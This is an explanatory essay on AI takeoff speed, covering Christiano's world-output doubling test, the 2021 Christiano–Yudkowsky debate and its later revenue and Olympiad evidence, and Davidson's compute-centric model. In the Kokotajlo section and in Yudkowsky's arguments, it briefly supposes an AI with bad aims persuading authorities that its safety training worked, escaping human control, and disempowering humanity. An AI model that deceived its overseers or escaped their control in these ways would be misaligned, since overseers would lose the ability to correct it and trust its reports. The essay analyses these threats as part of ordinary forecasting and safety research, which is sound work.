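# Testing AI takeoff claims against growth economics and investment data

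## Christiano's 2018 proposal to measure takeoff by economic growth

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects on the world to AI with overwhelming effects. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about how fast it will go, and for years they had no common way to measure it. In his February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Under this measure, a view about takeoff speed has implications for growth, investment and profit that anyone can compare with data.

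The essay revived the view, which the economist Robin Hanson had argued for in 2008, that AI would advance gradually. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents Christiano as Hanson's successor. Christiano held the view with reservations, giving a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Takeoff speed matters for safety mainly because it determines how much warning people get. If weaker systems transform the economy years before any system can threaten human control, engineers can try their safety methods on those weaker systems, and governments have time to react. If the change takes weeks, nearly all the preparation has to happen before AI has visibly changed the world. Most writers therefore treat slow takeoff as the safer case. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* agrees on balance, but finds the advantage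 less clear than people assume. As a reason for doubt, one reader of Christiano's essay argued that a well-behaved system may have to compete with several powerful, badly behaved systems in a slow takeoff, whereas it would compete only with humans in a fast one.

### The definition and its arithmetic

Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling, or the end of the human economy, comes without an earlier four-year doubling. If the two periods could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which a growing economy doubles lies inside a four-year period in which it also doubles. Christiano expected the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on.

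At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (the fourth root of 2 is 1.19), and doubling in one year requires 100%. The fastest East Asian economies of the last century sustained about 10% for long stretches. Christiano thus claims that the whole world will grow at nearly twice that pace for at least four years before growth reaches 100%. He thought that "merely very powerful" AI might bring growth of 50% a year, years before the 100% mark. He described the opposing view as one in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between.

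The word "slow" misleads many newcomers. For any given arrival date of superintelligent AI, AI has a larger effect at every earlier date in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Christiano also had in mind a takeoff lasting a few years, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries. Tom Davidson, a researcher who later built a model of the process, considers the term a misnomer. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

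### Why a slightly worse system should come first

Christiano argues that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so someone will be able to build a slightly less capable AI before anyone has an extremely capable one. He also argues that the slightly worse system would be nearly as useful, and would raise growth and military power almost as much. Because people will see advanced AI coming and invest heavily in it, he expects someone to build the worse system and sell its services. That system would therefore transform the world, including its economy, before the better one arrives.

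He also made the argument in terms of fundraising. Suppose a company can raise $X to train a system capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train a system that could only radically transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. By the same reasoning, a project with a quarter of the money should have come six months before that. Budgets would therefore grow fourfold a year, and a $100 billion project would follow a $100 million project from five years earlier. Many of the projects in between would have paying customers, so investors and statisticians would have plenty of data to examine before the final system was trained.

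The argument's weak point is the premise that halving the budget does not destroy most of the payoff. This is false for some technologies. A nuclear pile slightly below critical size, for example, produces almost no power. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule, but thought the rule otherwise had a very good record. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of fast takeoff, directed his main criticism at this premise.

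Christiano thought the strongest argument against his view came from comparing chimpanzees with humans. Their brains are much alike, yet chimpanzee technology stops at simple tools, so a small improvement in design seems to have produced an immense gain in power. If an almost-finished AI resembled a chimpanzee, nobody would earn much from it. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific or economic usefulness, and that the human talent for technology arose nearly as a side effect of selection for other things. Traits can improve suddenly when nobody is optimizing for them, but AI developers optimize directly for usefulness at every stage, so it should climb more steadily. This explains why the chimpanzee comparison might not apply to AI, but it gives no positive evidence that AI progress will be smooth.

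Christiano dealt with most other objections in the same way. He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is superb at it, and that AI that takes an intermediate time to deploy will come before AI that is quick to deploy. A reader suggested that a takeoff might hinge on a single algorithmic discovery that suddenly makes a whole class of problems tractable. Christiano replied that he knew of no such discovery with a significant economic effect, and that his view would change a lot if such discoveries turned out to be common.

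### How fast AI output would have to grow

A small calculation shows how the definition separates the two cases. It extends an example Christiano gave later, when discussing whether a slow takeoff might still look fast in the output figures.

Let human workers produce a fixed output of 1 a year. AI is a perfect substitute for them, so total output is 1 + A, where A is the output of AI, and A multiplies by g each year. Output doubles over the coming year when

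1 + gA = 2(1 + A), that is, when A = 1/(g − 2).

A one-year doubling happens only if g is greater than 2, and the first one begins when A reaches 1/(g − 2). Growth in this model only speeds up, so the four years just before then are the best candidate for an earlier four-year doubling.

| Yearly multiple of AI output (g) | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the four years before | Takeoff |
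|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.9-fold | slow |
| 3 | 1 | 1.98-fold | fast, by a hair |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5-fold | fast |

The switch comes at g = 2.97 if human output stays constant, and at about 3.2 if it grows by 3% a year. This fits Christiano's rough statement that the boundary is near a yearly tripling.

AI output follows a smooth exponential in every row of the table, so a takeoff can be fast in this sense without a sudden breakthrough. The AI sector only has to quadruple every year until its output is large relative to human output. At that rate, AI output grows from 1% to half of human output in under three years. At g = 2.5, it takes almost six years to grow from 1% to twice human output.

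The model's least realistic assumption is that AI and people are perfect substitutes. As long as they do different parts of a job, each makes the other more productive, so AI adds to output earlier and takeoff is slower. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that one such effect, AI's greater difficulty with long tasks than with short ones, would be enough to make takeoff unambiguously slow. Even so, in that discussion he raised his odds of a fast takeoff from 30% in 2018 to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of the probability lay close to the boundary between fast and slow, and he gave less than 10% to a truly abrupt jump. He added that the classification might depend on how AI research is valued against other mental work, because some reasonable methods would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one.

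### Precedents in the historical record

By Christiano's definition, a fast takeoff would be unprecedented if output has always doubled in 4n years before it doubled in n years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) tested this on estimates of world output reaching back into prehistory and found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginnings of agriculture, with no earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less.

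The second case is less certain because the record for those millennia is sparse. AI Impacts had to argue from the growth rate near the end of the preceding era, at which output would have taken around 45,000 years to double. The three centuries after 1300 AD are nearly a third exception, since output doubled during them but had not doubled over the 1,200 years before. However, output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, and then shrank for a time.

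The Industrial Revolution, the largest acceleration for which decent figures exist, was a slow takeoff, with slower doublings of economic output preceding faster ones. Agriculture may have been a fast takeoff, but the evidence consists of a few reconstructed figures thousands of years apart, and any doubling that fell between two of them would not show up. The record gives some support to Christiano's expectation of a slow takeoff, but it contains too few transitions to show that a fast one is improbable.

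### Whether world output is the right thing to measure

Two objections concern the measure itself. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell argues that real gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted output used to calculate growth, can fail to track any ordinary idea of economic progress. Its growth rate is an average of the growth rates of all goods, each weighted by its share of spending. Suppose an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People soon have plenty of food and spend most of their money on music. Once music takes three quarters of spending, measured growth is 2%, and it keeps falling towards 1%, even though everyone has as much food as before and music as well.

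AI could produce the same effect on a huge scale. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Trammell said that a product's share of spending is usually tiny while it is new and expensive, grows as it becomes affordable, and shrinks once it is abundant. If machines keep inventing things, spending will keep moving to whatever is still scarce, and growth could stay moderate even after full automation. Trammell thinks there is about a 50% chance that growth will peak at no more than ten times its present rate. From a base of 3%, that means 30%, the level that economists who study AI start to call explosive growth. Output would then double in a little over two and a half years. The statistics would therefore show a four-year doubling, but a one-year doubling might never happen, even if AI had completely transformed the world.

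The standard answer to worries about GDP is that statisticians' errors are too small to matter here. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers it unlikely that errors would be large and systematic enough to hide explosive growth. That answers the complaint that agencies are slow to add new products to their figures, but Trammell's problem would remain even if they measured everything perfectly. A better reply uses Trammell's own concessions. He accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well within one region over short periods, and Christiano's definition spans only about five years. He also tentatively grants that GDP growth may be a fair proxy for how fast the world seems to be changing, which is close to what people arguing about takeoff want to know. But GDP works best over short periods in which the range of goods hardly changes, and a takeoff could bring decades' worth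 of new goods in a few years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who was also the corresponding author of the AI Impacts study, objects that growth may speed up too late to be a useful warning. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* he argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different capabilities and follow after different delays. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than human workers in many jobs, and companies have to design products and build factories. Meanwhile, a single system that costs a million dollars a day could be the power behind a political faction. To bring about the point of no return, a system with bad aims might only need to persuade the authorities that its safety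 training had worked. Kokotajlo concludes that nobody should rely on faster growth as a warning of the point of no return, though he does not claim that the point of no return must come first.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonial expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not accelerate much until about 1850. Christiano replied in the comments that growth was already unusually fast by 1700. The population of the United Kingdom had grown by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even the lower rate, sustained from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, whereas it is usually estimated to have grown about 50-fold. He suggested that a present-day equivalent would be American output doubling in 15 years and then again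 in seven, with events becoming plainly strange during the second doubling, and said this would not surprise him. Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought.

Kokotajlo's point about delays does not depend on the example. Christiano's best reply was that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation and raise output in the months or years before a much better one appeared. Kokotajlo, who later reported this reply from a conversation, was not persuaded. When a commenter asked whether AI companies' share prices might give earlier notice, because investors try to anticipate future profits, he agreed that they were a significantly better measure than world GDP, though still not a great one.

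## The 2021 debate over spending, revenue and growth

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section in an online chat, and Christiano joined him that evening. They argued until November, along with several colleagues, including Carl Shulman, a researcher on the economics of advanced AI who agreed with Christiano on most points. Yudkowsky kept citing recent surprises in AI as evidence for his view without having forecast them, so Christiano wanted predictions that would prove true or false before any takeoff, and nearly all the ones he offered were about money.

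### What research costs and what it is worth

Christiano compares the cost of a piece of research with the value of its result. He is surprised when someone spends $X and gets something worth far more than $X, but not when the result is worth far less. Even a result worth ten times its cost does not surprise him if someone picked the example because it worked well. He reasons that a chance to turn a little money into a lot attracts more money, so people will already have taken the easy gains in any valuable field. Large jumps should therefore happen mostly where few people have tried, and become rare once an industry has invested trillions of dollars.

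Yudkowsky's favorite counterexample was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano replied that individual programmers had written the best Go programs until DeepMind put a large, well-funded team on the problem. He also estimated the size of the jump. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their wins and losses. DeepMind rated its best later system about 3,200 points above the top program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in roughly five. After allowing for extra hardware and a rating method that inflates scores at the top, Christiano conceded that the jump was about ten years ahead of trend, up from his initial estimate of five or six. He still denied that a mature industry would produce a similar jump unless spending also jumped, for example from $100 billion in all of history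 to $1 trillion in a single year.

In November Yudkowsky raised the new case of EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, perhaps a quarter of what DeepMind's comparable system would have needed. He thought this might refute Christiano, since he considered this kind of research the closest to general AI. Christiano answered that few people worked on the problem, that yearly gains of two to four times had been normal there, and that anything close to transforming the world would have at least a thousand times as much work put into it. He said that a clever insight that produced a big commercial application in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view, but that one would have to put numbers on "big" and "uncrowded". Without them, it is too easy to decide after a jump that the field must have been neglected.

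He did put figures on several of his expectations:

| Subject | Christiano's estimate for 2021 | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | about $10 billion a year | a rise into the trillions, together with hardware research |
| Hardware research | about $100 billion a year | as above |
| AI coding assistants | not yet useful | revenue starting below $10 million a year, then doubling annually |
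| Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips | a tenfold markup on its chips | competitors erode the markup |
| World output | growth of 3–4% a year | growth of 10% in some year before any catastrophe |

### Why Yudkowsky expected no boom

Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. He thought regulation would stop useful but limited AI from raising measured output. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it. Cheaper houses and better aircraft face similar barriers. World output also depends on long chains of production, so a large improvement at one step does little while the other steps stay slow. An AI powerful enough to escape human control would need no permits and could build its own economy.

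He also argued that self-improvement has a threshold, like a nuclear pile. Each fission in a pile causes, on average, k further fissions, so after n generations the reaction has changed by a factor of kⁿ. After 10,000 generations, the reaction shrinks to about a twenty-thousandth of its starting size if k is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. Yudkowsky used these two values to argue that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it.

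Christiano accepted that the feedback would eventually accelerate out of control, but not that it would start out so fast. He argued that AI would take over the work of improving AI when it became better at it than people, so progress at that point should be about as fast as people had been making it. If AI systems had been doubling in efficiency every year, the next doublings might take six months and then three. He also considered how long each AI system would need to become superintelligent without human help, and guessed that this time would halve every year. At that rate, going from two years to two hours would take about 13 years, so a system that needed two years would become superintelligent long before anyone could build one that needed two hours.

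Yudkowsky did not believe in this smooth curve. Ajeya Cotra, another participant, suggested that the real disagreement was about the first system able to improve itself without any help. Yudkowsky expected that system to improve itself quickly from the start, whereas Christiano expected it to do so slowly at first and then faster.

The pile shows that smooth changes can have abrupt effects, but it reacts quickly because each neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. At one generation a month, 10,000 generations would take more than 800 years. For AI to explode within days, each improvement would have to lead to much more than one further improvement of the same size, or the cycle would have to become extremely short. Yudkowsky thought both were likely for software that can rewrite itself and run on more chips, but he had no measurements of either.

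Yudkowsky also argued that the decisive prototype might come from an approach that receives little of the money. The world spent far more on other ways of traveling than the Wright brothers spent on their Flyer, yet that spending did not produce a slightly worse airplane a year earlier. For Christiano to be right, someone must spend $100 million on the crucial approach to AI before anyone else spends $1 billion on it. Yudkowsky thought this assumed far too much foresight, since even financial markets, where anyone can trade on what they know, had reacted late to Covid.

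Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and that by then aviation was an industry. Even nuclear weapons, the biggest exception to his rule, came from a country responsible for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. History supports Christiano here, since prototypes from outside the mainstream are common but ones that transform the world at once are very rare. Yudkowsky answered that AI would be different because its owners could give a working prototype 100 times as many chips without decades of further engineering.

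### Shulman's search for unregulated work

Shulman did not believe that regulation would block every large gain in output. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the transcript of their part of the debate, he goes through US GDP by sector, looking for work that AI could legally take over. Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, and the law already allows robotic factories. Tesla had given up plans for more fully robotic ones because the robots could not do enough of the tasks cheaply. Logistics is worth hundreds of billions, and warehouses are lightly regulated. Restaurants, grocery stores and hotels are worth around a trillion, much of it for taking orders and tracking stock. Finance is worth over a trillion, and AI could do some of its sales and management work. Software was worth close to half a trillion, and almost no rules govern how companies write it. Even in medicine and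 law, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice and serve many more clients.

Shulman concluded that highly capable chatbots that sold products and coached manual workers could more than double GDP. He thought this would hold even with a strong Baumol effect, in which tasks with lagging productivity slow total growth as other tasks are automated.

Yudkowsky objected that the survey listed reasons for optimism without saying how much to allow for things going badly. He said someone reasoning this way in early 2020 would have wrongly predicted that some country would build vaccine factories ahead of approval and sell doses early. Shulman replied that past growth figures already reflect a normal amount of stupidity, and that AI would still be a very large improvement after a similar discount. He added that pharmaceuticals are among the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy.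 Yudkowsky's better objection was that even if Amazon's warehouse costs fell to a tenth, it could not ship ten times as many goods, because demand would limit its sales. Shulman answered that Amazon had so far increased its sales faster than it had cut its logistics costs, and still had plenty of market share to win.

The survey shows that the law is compatible with a boom, but it doesn't show that a boom would have time to happen. Shulman expected broadly human-level AI to lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year. Most of the economic gain he predicted would have to come before then, from systems that make up for weaker general intelligence with advantages such as enormous experience.

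In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024), Shulman is asked why growth had not already risen. He answers that computers still do only a small share of the economy's tasks. When a country's population doubles and its capital catches up, its output doubles or more, because there are more people for every kind of work. More computing power adds to only some kinds of work, and the rest becomes the bottleneck. Historically, each doubling of computing power has brought a roughly 15% increase in the computer industry's revenue, or about one-fifth of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

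The amount of AI computing power was also still small. Shulman estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip does about as much computation as a human brain, so ten million of them would add about 0.1% to the computation done by eight billion people. He expects revenue to respond more strongly as AI takes on more tasks, until each doubling of computing power at least doubles revenue. He would be wrong if AI could do far more kinds of work and revenue still rose by only 15% per doubling.

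### Products and companies since 2021

The debate produced few bets. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who joined in, pointed out that the two sides agreed about almost everything before the abrupt change Yudkowsky expected. Ordinary world growth, for example, fits both views, because Yudkowsky expected it to last until that change and Christiano never claimed that the acceleration would have begun by now. Revenue is more informative, because Christiano and Shulman thought that limited AI would earn a great deal, while Yudkowsky doubted that economic conditions would allow it.

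Christiano's figures for coding assistants were much too low. Five annual doublings from $10 million a year in 2021 give $320 million in 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its coding agent Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its general release. Revenue would have had to double about every seven months to get from $10 million to that level.

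He was right about the order of events, though. He had predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and programmers were paying for GitHub Copilot and Cursor well before Claude Code existed. Yudkowsky can claim some credit too. He said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product like Codex, then OpenAI's new code-writing model. But he did not make the bet, and he added that he would not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years.

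Company revenue grew even faster. In December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of $30.5 billion. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Revenue roughly tripled in seven months, even if the two counts differ somewhat in method.

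This is good evidence for Shulman's claim that AI can earn a lot of money despite regulation. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view as a whole, because he had allowed for popular coding tools and a hundred-billion-dollar business in AI companions within ten years. Nor is it the kind of jump that would have surprised Christiano, since the money went to companies that had already spent heavily on research for years. Yudkowsky also noted that competition can keep a company's income far below the value its customers get, so revenue may understate what the products are worth.

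Christiano wrongly predicted that competitors, especially Google, would erode Nvidia's markup. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from about 65% in the fiscal year ending January 2022 to about 75% in the year ending January 2025. The company went from charging just under three times its production costs to charging four times.

The failure matters for takeoff because Christiano relies on competition to keep any one developer from getting far ahead. Before the AI boom, he could explain Nvidia's lead by the market being too small to attract serious rivals. By 2025 the market was enormous, yet the margin had grown. This shows that huge profits can take a long time to attract effective competition, though a lasting lead in chips does not show that one laboratory could get years ahead in AI. The failure also does not directly support Yudkowsky's view,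 because he declined to make a prediction.

### The Olympiad bet and the search for a kink

The clearest disagreement Christiano and Yudkowsky found was over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records his probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal result. Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company, said the model had worked under the same rules as human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access (quoted in Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

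Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so he earned one bit of credit. He would have lost only about an eighth of a bit if it had not happened. Christiano wrote in advance that an AI gold might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and less on the steady scaling of models. He would change his mind less if the AI could not solve the hardest problem, and OpenAI's model solved all but the last of the six. He also warned that the result would be little evidence about crowded fields, since few people had worked on proving theorems. Christiano did make a forecasting error, but the result is weak evidence against his main argument.

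Shulman had proposed a better test. He said he would conclude that Yudkowsky was right if he saw "huge kinks in loss graphs" for programming or for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest. A loss graph shows how a model's errors fall as its developers add computation or data. The kink would have to come from a single local discovery, not from larger inputs, and have a much bigger effect than past advances such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Yudkowsky agreed that such a kink was much more likely on his view, but he did not predict one within three years.

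Mathematics scores did rise abruptly. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, the best score was 2% before OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and 24% after it, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, almost exactly the 40% the median forecaster had expected. Todd had calculated in March 2025 that the trend would give 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

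Three people at OpenAI produced the Olympiad result in two months, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the team. They used general-purpose reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and could build on the company's existing models and computing power, so this result also seems less like a local discovery than the team's size and speed suggest. The announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, places the result at the end of a series of benchmarks whose problems take the best human solvers about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes each, which looks more like a steep trend than a break in one.

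These gains do not meet Shulman's condition. The scores track performance over time, while developers were also increasing the computation used to train models and to run them on each problem. A percentage score can also rise sharply when steady improvement carries a model past the difficulty of most problems in a test. The best candidate for a local discovery is using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, which may explain much of o3's jump. To count as Shulman's kink, it would have to produce, with computation and data held fixed, a far larger gain than the transformer did, and the published scores cannot establish that.

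## Davidson's 2023 model of compute, research and takeoff

Neither side in the 2021 debate had a model that calculated the length of takeoff from its assumptions. Davidson (2023) built one for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He took his equations for research and automation from growth economics and credits Shulman with many of the core ideas.

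### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson defines takeoff as starting when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and ending when it could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably automate the task within a year. There must also be enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. The 20% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low, because self-driving cars alone might reach it, and 50% was too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. About half of the world's $100 trillion annual output went to workers, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

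Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* explains why his definition of takeoff, unlike Christiano's doubling test, does not rely on output. A shortage of physical capital can hold output back, as can the delays Kokotajlo had pointed out. In Davidson's growth model, going from 100 billion to 1 trillion human-level AI systems might raise output by much less than a factor of two. His definition instead uses the share of tasks AI could automate, but that share is hard to measure.

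### The effective-compute gap

The model links AI's abilities to effective compute, which is the computation used on AI multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result, effective compute doubles on the same chips. For the largest training run,

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

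Davidson assumes that even 2020 algorithms could have produced AI able to do every cognitive task, given enough computation. His median guess is that this would have taken 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, more than 300 billion times the largest training run he cites. He guesses that AI able to do 20% of tasks would need 10³². The gap between the two requirements is a factor of 10,000, though he considers a factor as small as 10 or as large as 100 million plausible.

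The evidence for this figure is weak. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a factor of 90,000. He gets a factor of only 10 to 100 if he extrapolates from the slightly higher IQ scores of people with larger brains. But that comparison puts intelligence on a single scale, while AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. It might therefore automate 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest.

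### How research and automation feed back

Investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software. Both kinds of research raise effective compute, so developers can train AI that does more tasks. That AI does some of the research and raises output, which funds more investment.

If AI automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. If AI also does much more of its own half, output rises further, until the tasks left to people limit it. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and, with Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, by at most 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight. Davidson uses the same formula for research.

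For research itself, he uses semi-endogenous growth theory, in which research drives progress but each further gain takes more research than the last. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper Davidson co-wrote, give a standard form of the equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and E is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work in parallel, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly further gains become harder to find.

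The returns to research are r = λ/β. When research grows steadily, each doubling of research effort brings r doublings of efficiency. Davidson estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative research spending produced about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. For hardware, he estimated about five doublings of computation per dollar.

Once AI does all the software research, E no longer depends on hiring. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A if r is greater than 1. With λ = 1, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before if r = 1.25, and 19% longer if r = 0.8. A fairly small error in r can therefore change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. Even if r starts above 1, physical limits must eventually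 bring it below 1.

### From eight years to three

Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. After that, spending on software research grows by about 25% a year. Each doubling of research spending doubles software efficiency 1.25 times, so efficiency rises by 31% a year. Global spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the share of those chips used in the largest training run triples annually until it reaches a cap. As a result, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold a year later. At the average rate of about 3.2-fold a year, it grows 10,000-fold in eight years.

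| Version of the estimate | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Constant average growth, no automation | 8 years |
| Investment modeled in more detail, no automation | 12 years |
| AI also automates research and output | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

The simulations give a shorter takeoff than the best-guess run for two reasons. Davidson excluded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which reduced the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. The middle 80% of simulated takeoffs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. In his personal estimate, Davidson kept the three-year median but widened the range to between about four months and 20 years, because progress might jump or companies might be slow to use new systems.

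The compute requirement affects the answer most. With a median of 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶, the median takeoff shortens to 1.7 years, and the median date for full automation moves from 2043 to about 2034. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. The largest training run also still uses a small share of the world's chips, so a developer can cross much of the gap just by using more chips. The next most important inputs are the size of the gap, the penalty for duplicated research and the returns to software research. If the requirement stays fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up the remaining research.

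### Growth before full automation

The simulations also show how fast the economy and the technology would be growing at each stage. These are the median doubling times, in years:

| Time before full automation | World output | Software efficiency | Computation per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 21.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 5 years | 8.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

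In the model, output grows by about 9% a year five years before full automation and by about 33% a year two years before. If growth rises smoothly between these dates, output increases by roughly 80% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, just short of the doubling that Christiano's test requires for a slow takeoff. Davidson warns that the growth figures are too high because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it. He also assumes how fast investment grows, whereas the later GATE model derives this from expected returns.

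In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten years to go from being used for 20% of tasks to being used for more than 95%. This assumes that AI shares human aims. He expects use to lag behind ability because companies adopt technology slowly, threatened workers and firms will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions. He expects much less delay inside AI companies, and therefore gives a 15% chance that AI will add less than $3 trillion a year to world output before some system could disempower humanity.

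Early data are consistent with a long delay. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

### Kannegieter's case for longer timelines

In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Trent Kannegieter accepts the model's central feedback but gives five reasons to expect full automation later. These reasons are more relevant to the date of full automation than to the length of takeoff.

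His most basic objection is to the compute requirement. He argues that models of the 2020 type cannot reason abstractly at any size, so progress may pause until researchers find something new. The steep rise in FrontierMath scores makes a long pause look less likely. But developers achieved that rise partly with new training methods, so it doesn't show that 2020 algorithms would have been enough. Davidson's model treats every such method as a gain in efficiency, which would be misleading if the older algorithms could not produce some abilities at any scale.

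Kannegieter also expects a shortage of good data, as AI-written text fills the internet and copyright suits restrict what developers may use. Davidson acknowledges that his model leaves out data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, however, models now learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, while biology depends on slower and more expensive experiments. A data shortage therefore seems more likely to delay the automation of the wider economy than of AI research.

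Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1, which assumes that researchers duplicate more of each other's work, delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 in the best-guess scenario. Ten times as many researchers make progress five times as fast when λ is 0.7, but only 26% faster when it is 0.1, a very pessimistic assumption. One commenter found a delay of two or three years with other settings, and objected that an assistant that doubles a researcher's speed does not duplicate anyone's work.

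Kannegieter also expects automation to raise output by less than Davidson assumed, leaving less to invest, though he later accepted that AI's share of spending could rise to compensate. He estimates that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, would cause a 20-month delay. In an April 2023 survey he cites, scholars put the chance of an attack within a year at 24% on average, but none occurred. The risk of an attack remains, and Davidson's model doesn't account for it.

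### Davidson's later work on the feedback

In 2023 Davidson thought it more likely than not that software progress could accelerate on its own after full automation. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Forethought, the research group where he now works, puts the chance at about 50%. It gives about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for greater chip production alone.

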